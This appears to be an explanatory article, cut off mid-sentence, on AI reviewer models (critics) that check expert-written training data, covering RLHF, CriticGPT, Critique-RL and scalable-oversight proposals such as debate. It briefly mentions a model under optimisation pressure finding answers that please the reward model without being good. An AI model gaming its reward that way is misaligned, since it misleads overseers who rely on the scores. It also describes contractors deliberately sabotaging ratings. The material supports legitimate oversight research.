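# AI systems that review experts' work while the experts train models

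## What experts do when they train a model, and where an AI reviewer comes in

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. That training gives it broad knowledge but does little to make it follow instructions. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers train it further on material that people produce for the purpose. Contractors with no special background can produce this material for everyday chat, but for medicine, law, engineering or finance, developers hire experts in the field to write, grade or correct it.

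Experts sometimes overlook exceptions, contradict what they wrote earlier, or give a high grade to an answer that only looks right. A reviewer model, which researchers often call a critic, is a second AI system that reads the experts' material and comments on it before the developer accepts it as training data. Its job differs from that of the trained model, which learns from the experts' work, but a developer may build both from the same underlying system.

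### Model answers, ratings and rubrics

The simplest thing an expert can supply is a model answer, also called a demonstration. The expert reads a prompt and writes the reply that the trained model should give. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an influential early account of the method, describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, chosen for their results on a screening test rather than for expertise in a field, and had them write answers to requests such as brainstorming a list or summarising a text.

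Experts also rate a model's answers. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each with two answers, one marked as better. The contractors also scored answers for quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for specific faults, such as made-up facts or harmful advice.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. Some contractors only apply rubrics, such as Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist described by Nieman Lab, who reads anonymised chat histories for the platform Outlier and rates the replies against one. Others write the rubrics themselves. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means roughly "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer who joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data. They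 wrote questions that a user might put to a chatbot, then ideal answers, then a detailed list of what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers checked the results. According to the article, a model can improve at coding by trial and error because a computer can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria that can be used instead.

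### How a model learns from this material

Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers written by experts. It shows the model a prompt with the expert's answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to produce those words. Over many examples (InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts), the model comes to write and reason more like the experts.

Ratings feed into reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which takes two further steps. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the answers that people preferred tend to get the higher numbers. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on about 33,000 prompts for this. The main model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more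 likely. For this last step InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The procedure also subtracts points when the model drifts too far from its fine-tuned starting point, because a model under enough pressure to score well can find answers that please the reward model without being good. (The formulas come later, with the discussion of how an exchange becomes training data.)

The method worked well. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

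Rubrics can be used at the same stage as the reward model. A person or a grading model scores each answer against the rubric's criteria, and the model being trained learns to raise its total score. The training signal is whatever a developer uses to update the model being trained, such as a corrected answer, a preference pair, a critique or a score.

### Why errors matter, and why they get harder to see

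A mistake in a rating can have a wider effect than a mistake in a model answer, which is only one bad example among thousands. The reward model may learn the pattern behind the mistaken rating and apply it to every answer it scores. A wrong criterion in a rubric has a similarly wide effect, because every answer that meets it gets credit for the same error.

Even careful raters often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, about as often as researchers had agreed with one another in earlier work on summaries. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained them 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Raters can disagree without either being wrong, because many prompts have no single best answer. But when raters give a ranking without reasons, a reviewer can't tell a lapse of attention from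 a considered difference of taste. Developers also cause some inconsistency. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, then asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same answer could deserve a different rank at each stage.

Working conditions also cause errors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to a contractor who sometimes chose answers at random, or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. A reviewer model might catch either kind of bad rating, but it would have no information about the motive.

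As models improve, their mistakes become rarer and less obvious. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. The rater has to find the remaining faults in text that is otherwise fluent and on topic. The work to be checked has also grown longer. A rater can check a short summary against its source in a minute or two, but a legal memorandum with thirty citations may take an afternoon. Raters without that much time will reward answers that look right, and the model will learn to produce such answers whether or not they are correct. 凤凰网 describes this as a known problem with chatbots trained on ratings, which became very good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work.

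Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, uses AI to help people judge AI outputs they could not judge well alone. Using a reviewer model is one way to do this.

### The exchange between expert and reviewer

The process has five steps. Suppose that an attorney is writing a rubric for questions about property law.

1. The expert makes a claim. The attorney writes that a good answer must call an oral agreement to sell land unenforceable. Model answers and ratings contain claims too, such as "this diagnosis is correct" or "answer A is better than answer B".
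2. The reviewer model objects. It attaches a flag, meaning one specific objection, to that line of the rubric. Here the flag contains a counterexample, a case that meets the claim's conditions but makes its conclusion false: the buyer has already paid, moved in and built a house on the land. Courts in many US states may enforce an oral agreement on such facts.
3. The expert answers. The attorney can accept the flag, reject it with a reason, or narrow the claim. She changes the line to say that such agreements are generally unenforceable and adds the exception.
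4. The system records the original line, the flag, her reply and the final wording.
5. The developer trains a model on the record. The new line can score the trained model's answers, and the attorney's verdict on the flag can help to train the reviewer model.

Without the flag, the rubric would have taken points from any answer that correctly mentioned the exception.

A reviewer model's flag may be spurious, either because the problem isn't real (the reviewer model cites a court decision that does not exist) or because it is too trivial to matter. Researchers therefore measure a reviewer model's precision, the share of its flags that are right, as well as its recall, the share of real errors that it flags. The expert can also err by following the reviewer model when it is wrong (over-reliance) or ignoring it when it is right (under-reliance).

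A reviewer model can check the trained model's output on the expert's behalf. For example, the trained model writes some code, and the reviewer lists suspected bugs for the expert to consult before rating it. The reviewer can also check what the expert has written, as in the attorney's case. These two roles can overlap, since flagging a problem in an answer that the expert has just rated highly also calls the rating into question.

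Researchers have studied AI review of the trained model's output much more than AI review of experts' own writing. The best-known example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, which wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code for human raters. Review of model output is also easier to study, because researchers can plant a known bug in a program and count how often the reviewer model finds it. The results only partly apply to review of experts' writing. An expert who wrote a rubric has to decide whether to concede a mistake, while a person judging a model's code has little at stake. The expert may also know the subject better than the reviewer model does, in which case more of the model's objections should be rejected.

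### The expert-training industry and its bans on AI

Paid expert training has become a large business. Scale AI, one of the older suppliers, began with contractors who labelled text and images. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) reported that the company had gradually enlisted better-paid people with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, and a dermatologist could earn as much as $250 an hour there. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which averages a little over $130 each. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train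 Models* (2026). At the low end, most of Partika's projects at Outlier averaged $17 to $20 an hour. Many of these contractors are not allowed to use AI in the work. Cox obtained a document that forbids people who review other contractors' work for OpenAI to use AI, including Grammarly, for reviewing or for writing feedback. Mercor told him that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. The company also requires time-tracking software, partly to stop contractors from using AI to critique the AI, according to Mint.

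These bans address a different practice from the exchange described above. A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's critique submits a machine's judgement under a person's name, and the developer who trains on it may never find out. When the developer builds a reviewer model into the process, the expert can commit to a view first, the model's flags arrive separately, and the record shows who contributed what. The expert also sees the grounds for each objection. By contrast, the document that Cox obtained instructs reviewers who suspect AI use to keep their reasons from the contractor, so that contractors do not learn what to hide. Still, an expert who accepts every flag without reading it produces much the same data as the contractor with the chatbot. Keeping a record makes that pattern visible but does not solve the problem.

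### Origins: TEIRESIAS, debate and recursive reward modeling

Programs that question experts about their contributions are older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned with if-then rules taken from human specialists. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a tool that helped a specialist find and fix faults in such a system's rules. Davis developed it around MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics based on details the user entered about a patient's infection.

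Davis printed a session from December 1975 in which he played the expert himself, after deleting one of MYCIN's rules to create a fault. MYCIN listed two bacteria as likely causes of an infection. The expert replied that one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, was wrong and that two others were missing. TEIRESIAS then worked backwards through the record of MYCIN's reasoning. *Pseudomonas* had come from a rule that applied only when the organism's broader category was unknown, and the category was unknown because no rule for establishing it had succeeded for this patient. The expert confirmed that the existing rules were correct, so the explanation had to be a missing rule, and TEIRESIAS prompted him for one that would establish the category. Davis thought the method's main advantage was this focus on a particular mistake, because specialists find it hard to say what they know in general but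 much easier to say what they know that would have prevented the mistake.

After the expert typed in a rule, TEIRESIAS compared it with a statistical summary of existing rules on the same topic. It printed "I hate to criticize, Dr. Davis, but did you know" and then noted that most similar rules also mentioned where the organism had entered the body. The expert agreed to add a clause about this and turned down a second suggestion. The program checked that the rule's conditions did not contradict one another, asked the expert why he had added it, and stored the reason with his name and the date. It then reran the case. All three errors were gone, and the expert made the final judgment on whether the new result was right.

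This exchange already had most of the parts of the modern one, except that the corrected rule went straight into the program and no model had to learn from it. It also had one of the same weaknesses. The summary behind the criticism drew on just six rules and could show only that the new rule was unusual, not that it was wrong. Davis acknowledged that the method assumed that the existing rules were correct and a good guide to future ones. Where they were not, he wrote, the system might "continue stubbornly down the wrong path". In the clause that the expert accepted, TEIRESIAS had filled in the gastrointestinal tract because that was the point of entry in the patient under discussion. This ensured that the rule would work for that patient, but Davis noted that the right clause might have been more general.

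Two proposals from 2018 addressed a different worry, that AI systems would produce work too complex for people to check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue over a question, each attacking the weak points in the other's case, and a human judge decides between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. Later that year, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling, in which developers train AI assistants on tasks that people can judge, use those assistants to help people judge somewhat harder tasks, and repeat. Both proposals leave the final judgment to a person and need AI systems that can find real faults and describe them clearly enough for that person to check.

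## Training a model to find errors

In an early attempt to build such a system, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI language models to point out faults in short summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Each summary responded to a prompt about a passage of text, such as "Summarize the story's setting". The task was fairly easy, and a person could check a summary in ten minutes or less.

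### Learning from critiques that people wrote

Contractors produced the training data in rounds. They first wrote summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on them. Contractors then read that model's summaries, marked whether each had a flaw, described any flaw and wrote a better version. The researchers trained a new model on all of this material. In the last round, contractors read the new model's critiques and marked whether each was valid and helpful. The final model also learned to predict those marks.

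In one example, the passage was a story about a hard-working king called "Minecraft Steve". The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

The final model critiqued every summary it read, including perfect ones, because its training required it to. The model also predicted how helpful each critique would be, which partly made up for this, because the researchers could use the predictions to put the most promising critiques first.

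To test whether the critiques helped, the researchers gave contractors longer passages, each with a question and a summary, and asked them to list every fault in the summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. Those with help listed about 50% more faults. They found at least one fault in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. They also gave the summaries lower marks, an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

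Some of the extra faults may not have been real. Contractors edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, so they may have accepted some bad ones. Saunders and colleagues checked this with misleading summaries written by other contractors, each containing a deliberate flaw that its writer had recorded. People found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. These writers also judged whether each listed fault was valid, and accepted 71% of the faults listed with help and 73% of those listed without it. The average number of valid faults per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help, so the model's critiques made the lists longer without making them noticeably less accurate.

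Most of the additional faults were minor, and many were details that the summary had left out. Contractors also rated the model's critiques as helpful much less often than critiques written by people. But larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, and their ability to find faults in their own summaries improved even faster. This matters for AI review in general, because a reviewer model has to keep up with the trained model as it improves.

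The researchers also tested whether a model could detect faults that its critiques failed to mention. They had it write two summaries for the same question, then compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the summary with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person rated how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the summary with the milder critique. Choosing by the model's estimates gave better summaries, so the model had some information about quality that its critiques did not convey. This gap was about the same size in small and large models.

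The gap also appeared on logic puzzles, but on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension tests the critiques worked better than the estimates. A gap does not necessarily mean that the model detected a specific fault and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a contractor's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have problems. A developer could still use such an estimate, for example by sending a suspicious answer to a second expert even when the critique is empty or vague.

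### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code and replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. Their reviewer model CriticGPT, from the GPT-4 family, reads a programming request and its answer, then flags problems, quoting the piece of code each one concerns.

One request was for a Python function that opens a file but refuses access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer converted the file's location to a full path and checked whether the path started with "/safedir". A file in "/safedir_private" passes this check because that directory's name starts with the same characters. CriticGPT quoted the faulty line and explained that users could get around it with a similarly named directory or a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location. It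 recommended a Python function that compares two paths one directory at a time. The objection is correct, but the recommended function would block only the similarly named directories because it does not follow links.

CriticGPT's other criticisms of the same code were weaker. One was that the function might create vulnerabilities by opening files only for reading, which the request had not ruled out. Another was that an error message might reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these issues.

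The training had four steps:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written and inserted subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing reviewer model on the altered code and were asked to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three tries. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
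2. The same contractors compared three model-written critiques of the altered code with their own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and how good it was overall.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings.
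4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the reviewer model to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Steps 2 to 4 are the same as in ordinary RLHF, except that the output being rated is a critique. The inserted bugs are new, and they solve two problems with rating critiques. A contractor who compares critiques of unaltered code has to work out whether an obscure claim is true and whether all the critiques have missed something important. When the answer is unclear, style can sway the rating. Many programs also contain no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them reveals little about which critique is better at finding one. A contractor who has inserted a bug knows about at least one error and can give higher ratings to the critiques that found it.

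The evidence supports this reasoning. Two contractors who compared the same pair of critiques agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug. McAleese and colleagues also trained versions of the reviewer model using only unaltered code. These versions did much worse on both inserted bugs and bugs ChatGPT had made by itself. However, GPT-4 scored that comparison, and the researchers did not repeat it with human raters.

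Inserted bugs tend to be more severe than natural ones and include a different mix of mistakes. CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Developers who trained a model on inserted errors in another field would face the same risk. For example, an attorney could remove a key exception from a sound memorandum and record the change, but a model trained on such edits might look mainly for missing exceptions.

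### Choosing between thorough and accurate critiques

A longer critique is more likely to include any particular bug, but also more likely to flag a problem that isn't real. Suppose a program has four bugs. A critique with two flags, both correct, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. A critique with five flags, three of them correct, has a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. The longer critique suits a developer who must not miss a bug, while the shorter one wastes less of the reader's time.

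Reinforcement learning pushed CriticGPT towards short, precise critiques. On natural bugs, CriticGPT could even be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write a critique. The researchers therefore added a search, called Force Sampling Beam Search, that runs each time CriticGPT reviews an answer.

The search starts by forcing the model to quote part of the code, so that it has to comment on something. It generates four versions of this opening, and the reward model scores them. The search keeps the best two, forces each to continue with another quotation, and generates four continuations of each. It repeats this until it has done four rounds. The first round produces 4 candidates and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8, which makes 28 in total:

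4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28

The search then picks the candidate with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

where a highlight is a quoted passage with a comment. The length modifier is a number that the developer sets. Suppose that the two critiques above are among the candidates, with reward-model scores of 1.0 for the one with two highlights and 0.7 for the one with five. If the modifier is 0.05, the short critique wins by 1.10 to 0.95. If the modifier is 0.2, the long one wins by 1.7 to 1.4. The developer can thus ask for more flags without retraining the model, and the reward-model score still counts against padding a critique with bad ones.

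McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, whose critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlights. Each step up made the critiques more thorough but also added spurious claims. They used the four-highlight setting for most of their experiments but did not know which was best for producing training data. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings separately at each setting and train a model on each set of ratings, which they considered too expensive.

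### How CriticGPT compared with human reviewers

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes to write each critique. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

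On natural bugs, the raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. These bugs came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier contractor had marked down with a clear explanation of the fault. Because someone had already found each bug, the result doesn't cover natural bugs that people tend to miss. On inserted bugs, which were harder to find, the raters preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of them than the contractors did.

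McAleese and colleagues examined the human critiques to see why. The main reason was that contractors made fewer comments. Some also lacked the specialist knowledge a task needed, such as knowledge of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot. The researchers thought that other people could surely outperform the model. An expert reviewing work in their own specialty might well do so.

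Contractors also worked as a team with CriticGPT. Each began with a form that already contained the model's critique, and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted the model's comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were much more thorough than those of people working alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer nitpicks and fake bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people alone. At a similar level of thoroughness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did at any search setting.

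The raters showed no clear preference for that improvement. They preferred the teams' critiques to those of people alone 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's 63% of the time, with overlapping margins of error. Starting from the model's list may also have influenced where the contractors looked, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have found if they had read the code first.

In another experiment, the researchers looked for errors that were already in training data. They ran a version of CriticGPT without the search on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT had learned to criticise only code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially.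 When a second contractor rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so it is not the share of all "flawless" answers that were bad. The recheck without critiques was not limited to such answers. Some of the difference between the two rechecks therefore comes from CriticGPT's choice of answers and some from the critique's effect on the contractor, and the experiment does not separate them. In the other 76% of cases, the contractor did not find a problem that serious. Still, a developer could use a reviewer model to choose which old ratings to recheck first. The researchers found that starting with the critiques their reward model scored highest turned up more real problems and fewer fake ones.

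In the CriticGPT study, critiques often caught bugs that yes-or-no judgements missed. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to judge whether a piece of code had an inserted bug, without explaining why. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, reviewer models still caught the bug about 54% of the time. In Saunders and colleagues' work on summaries, yes-or-no judgements had contained information that the critiques lacked, so a developer may get more from using both.

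### Limits of the CriticGPT experiments

The programs were short, with answers in the training data averaging roughly 300 to 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and CriticGPT could not look through a project with many files. The researchers did not study bugs that are spread across many lines and hard to pin to one place. These results may not apply to the much longer programming jobs that AI systems have taken on since 2024.

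CriticGPT still reported many nitpicks and fake bugs, at a rate well below ChatGPT's but far above that of human reviewers. In one sample, it reviewed encryption code that a person had written, and at least one of its comments described a bug that did not exist. A programmer would need some knowledge of cryptography to notice the mistake.

Critiques from an early version of the reviewer model did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult competition problems. The contractors saw two solutions to a problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed them, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution to these problems, while the reviewer model had only one attempt at each critique. The researchers suspect that this imbalance explains the result, but they did not test whether more attempts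 at each critique would have helped.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether critiques lead to a better trained model. McAleese and colleagues measured whether critiques helped people catch bugs, and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and a better model. Because of the expense, they did not test this by training one coding model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help and another on ordinary ratings, then comparing the two. They also cautioned that a reviewer model can introduce its own biases, which the trained model may learn if they are consistent across many ratings.

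### Rewarding critiques that improve the answer

CriticGPT required months of work by paid raters. Many newer methods have a second model revise the answer using the critique, and reward the reviewer model if the answer improves. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced one such method, CTRL. The reviewer model criticises a program, another model revises it, and a computer runs the new version to check whether it works. The result determines the reward, so nobody has to write or rate a critique.

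This kind of reward can produce a reviewer model that is bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, demonstrated the problem on maths questions with known answers. They tried three rewards:

- 1 point if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise
- the change in correctness, which is 1 for a repaired answer, −1 for a spoiled one and 0 if nothing changes
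- 1 point for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 if the final answer is wrong

With either of the first two rewards, the reviewer model became too cautious. Its critiques turned fewer right answers wrong but did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. The two rewards differ only by a term for whether the original answer was right, which the critique can't change, so it makes sense that they had similar effects. The 1-and-0.2 reward made the model too aggressive. Its critiques fixed more wrong answers but still turned right ones wrong.

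To see why in a simplified case, suppose that an objection always makes a right answer wrong and corrects a wrong one half the time, and that the answer stays the same without an objection. With 1 point for every right final answer, the reviewer model scores highest on average by objecting only when the answer is more than two-thirds likely to be wrong. With the 1-and-0.2 reward, that threshold falls to about 29%. Neither reward directly trains the model to estimate that likelihood well.

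Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first stage, the reviewer model earns a point when its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key, whatever happens next. The second stage adds the revised answer to the reward:

reward = revised answer right (1 or 0) + 0.2 × verdict right (1 or 0) − 0.01 × drift

The drift penalty works as in ordinary RLHF, but it measures drift from the model at the end of the first stage, which helps preserve that model's judgement.

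They tested the method on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, using small models with 3 billion parameters both to answer and to review:

| Reviewer model | Answers right after revision | Verdicts right on the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Critique-RL improved verdicts much more than it improved final answers. Its benefit also varied between tests. With 7-billion-parameter models, it added almost 13 percentage points on MATH but only 2.4 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions. With smaller models, a reviewer model that had only been fine-tuned reduced the share of right answers on AQuA from 50.0% to 46.5%, while Critique-RL raised it to 56.7%. Wrong verdicts still lowered scores. When the researchers supplied the correct verdicts from the answer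 key, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on MATH rose from 48.6% to 53.3%.

Accurate verdicts are even more important for reviewing experts' work, because experts are right much more often than these small models. Suppose a reviewer model's verdicts are right 82.8% of the time, for right and wrong answers alike. On MATH, where 63% of the original answers were wrong, about 89% of its objections would be correct. If it reviewed an expert whose statements were wrong only 5% of the time, about 20% of its objections would be correct, so the expert would have to reject four for every one worth accepting.

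Several 2026 papers change what the reviewer model gets credit for. *ReCrit*, which covers scientific questions, uses the change in an answer after criticism as the training target. It treats a change from right to wrong as a form of sycophancy, meaning that a model gives in to a challenge it should have resisted. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* uses a weaker model to criticise a stronger one, much as a reviewer model may know less than the expert it reviews. It keeps a critique for training only if the stronger model's revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. The second condition is needed because a strong model may fix its own mistake even after reading a vague or irrelevant critique.

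Other work has made reviewer models smaller and more specialised. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to detect whether an answer misreports data from a table. Reinforcement learning alone produced garbled output, so the model first trained on critiques from a stronger one, which taught it the right format and some useful habits. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small models to review the work of coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming jobs over many steps). The reviewers look for 12 predefined types of error and give one or two sentences of advice on each. Their instructions forbid them to suggest specific code, so that they concentrate on the agent's overall plan.

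### Training reviewers without an answer key

Most of these rewards need an automatic check of the final answer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) addresses tasks that have no such check, which include much of experts' work. The reviewer model's critique earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the answering model follows the advice, and the targeted part of the answer improves. The method trains the two models in turn so that the reviewer model's advice stays within what the answering model can do but still pushes it to improve. The approach is harder to apply to human experts because reinforcement learning needs a very large number of revisions, which a model can produce far more cheaply than a person can.

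Another option is to learn from what people do with an AI system's work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used about 38,000 conversations between users and a coding agent. They divided these into roughly 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent finished. For some segments, they could measure how much of the agent's code people had kept:

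code survival = lines still present in the final version ÷ lines that the agent wrote or changed

The researchers could measure code survival for only 4% of the segments. To learn from the rest, they drew up a checklist of 24 features, which AI models suggested and human experts refined. Some features describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Others describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work. OpenAI's o3 model filled in the checklist for every segment without seeing whether the code had survived. The researchers then trained a reviewer model with 4 billion parameters to predict the checklist answers and, where they had measured it, code survival. The small model took about one second per segment, while o3 took 17.

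To test the reviewer model, Wang and colleagues had coding agents make eight attempts at each programming problem and used the model to choose one. They counted only the 148 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. Choosing at random gave a working solution 57.9% of the time. Using a reviewer model trained on code survival without the checklist raised this to 63.6%, and adding the checklist raised it to 73.8%.

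A reviewer model trained only on artificial programming tasks with automatic tests scored 45.6%, which is worse than choosing at random. It was also no better than chance at predicting which code people would keep. Developers who train a reviewer model where answers are easy to check may therefore find that it works poorly on experts' work. Small choices in training also mattered. The version that scored 73.8% counted a segment as successful only if all of its code survived, while a version that tried to predict the exact fraction of code that survived scored 45.6%.

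This reviewer model gives scores and ticks boxes instead of writing objections, so it is better suited to choosing which work to check or keep than to explaining a mistake to an expert. But Wang and colleagues ran a small version of the test that was missing for CriticGPT, in which they trained a model on material the reviewer had selected. They fine-tuned a coding model with 30 billion parameters on 3,673 segments and tested it on 500 problems. The model solved 233 problems before fine-tuning, 231 after training on randomly chosen segments, and 239 after training on the segments the reviewer had scored highest. A gain of six problems could easily be due to chance. The model solved 252 after training on segments whose code had survived in full, which were chosen without the reviewer model.

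## Finding contradictions in an expert's work

An expert's work contains a contradiction when two parts of it cannot both be right, or when one part breaks a rule the expert had to follow. A reviewer model can find a contradiction by comparing two pieces of text, even if it knows too little about the subject to tell which is wrong. Contradictions are therefore a good target for a reviewer model that knows less than the expert.

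### What the reviewer model compares

The location of the conflict determines what the developer has to give the reviewer model.

| Where the conflict lies | What the reviewer model needs | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Within one explanation | The whole explanation | Each statement with the others |
| Between an explanation and its score | The explanation, the score and a definition of each score | The strengths and faults described with the score given |
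| Between a judgement and the guidelines | The prompt, the answer, the judgement and the guidelines | The judgement with the one that the guidelines require |
| Between judgements on similar cases | The expert's earlier judgements and a way to search them | The two judgements, and any difference between the cases that could justify them |
| Between experts | Both experts' judgements and reasons | Their remarks about the same aspect of the same answer |
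| Between a claim and its source | The claim and the text of the source | The claim with the passage cited for it |

Some of these checks are easy to set up. A physician might write that a patient has no drug allergies and then, two paragraphs later, rule out penicillin because of an earlier reaction. The reviewer model can detect this contradiction from the explanation alone. If it also has the score, it can detect a 5 out of 5 attached to an explanation that lists three serious errors.

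A model that checks an expert's judgement against guidelines needs the version that applied when the expert made it. OpenAI, for example, changed the InstructGPT contractors' priorities between training and the final evaluation. A reviewer model that checked all their work against one version would report contradictions where nobody had made a mistake.

Comparing an expert's judgements on similar cases takes the most work, because nothing in one case refers to the other. An expert's 1,000 past ratings form 499,500 pairs, so the system first has to search for the closest matches. It then has to decide whether the cases really are alike. Two legal questions may differ only in the name of a state, and that may change the answer.

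Some contradictions are circular, as when an expert prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward model can fit all three preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. A program can find such circles without a language model by drawing an arrow from each preferred answer to the one it beat and checking whether following the arrows ever leads back to the start. A full ranking can't contain a circle because it puts all the answers in one order. Circles appear when the expert judges pairs separately, perhaps on different days. The expert may have made a slip, or may have looked mainly at accuracy in one pair and at clarity in another. Asking the expert to rank all three answers together is a simple way to find out.

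To check a claim against its source, the model needs the source's text. Without it, the model has to rely on memory and may invent a passage. Even with the text, the comparison shows only whether the source supports the claim, and the source may be outdated or wrong.

### An example: the unsupported drug dose

Suppose a rubric for medical questions allows at most 2 out of 5 for any answer that gives a drug dose without support. The trained model recommends 400 mg of ibuprofen for migraine and cites nothing. A pharmacist gives this answer a 4 and comments that it is clear and accurate.

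The score and the comment fit together, so a reviewer model that saw only these would find nothing wrong. With the rubric and the answer as well, it can work through these steps:

1. It looks for rules in the rubric that limit a score and might apply to this answer. It finds the cap on unsupported doses.
2. It checks whether the answer gives a dose, and finds "400 mg".
3. It searches the answer and the user's prompt for support, such as a citation or a leaflet that the user pasted in. It finds none.
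4. It works out the highest score that the rubric allows, which is 2, and compares this with the pharmacist's 4.
5. It writes a flag that quotes the rule, the dose and the score.

The flag should point out the conflict without telling the pharmacist to lower the score, because the conflict has several possible causes. She may have forgotten the rule, in which case the score should be 2. She may think the rule is too strict for a standard dose printed on the packet. The rubric would then need an exception, and the developer would have to recheck earlier scores given under the old rule. She may have taken "without support" to mean "medically unjustified", while the rubric's author meant "without a citation". Or the reviewer model may have overlooked a source, and the flag is wrong. Her answer to the flag can show which of these happened. The second and third call for a change to the rubric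 instead of the score.

### Meta's Model-in-the-Loop system

Meta has tested AI checks against written guidelines in its own production of training data. Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, describe a system that uses models in three roles:

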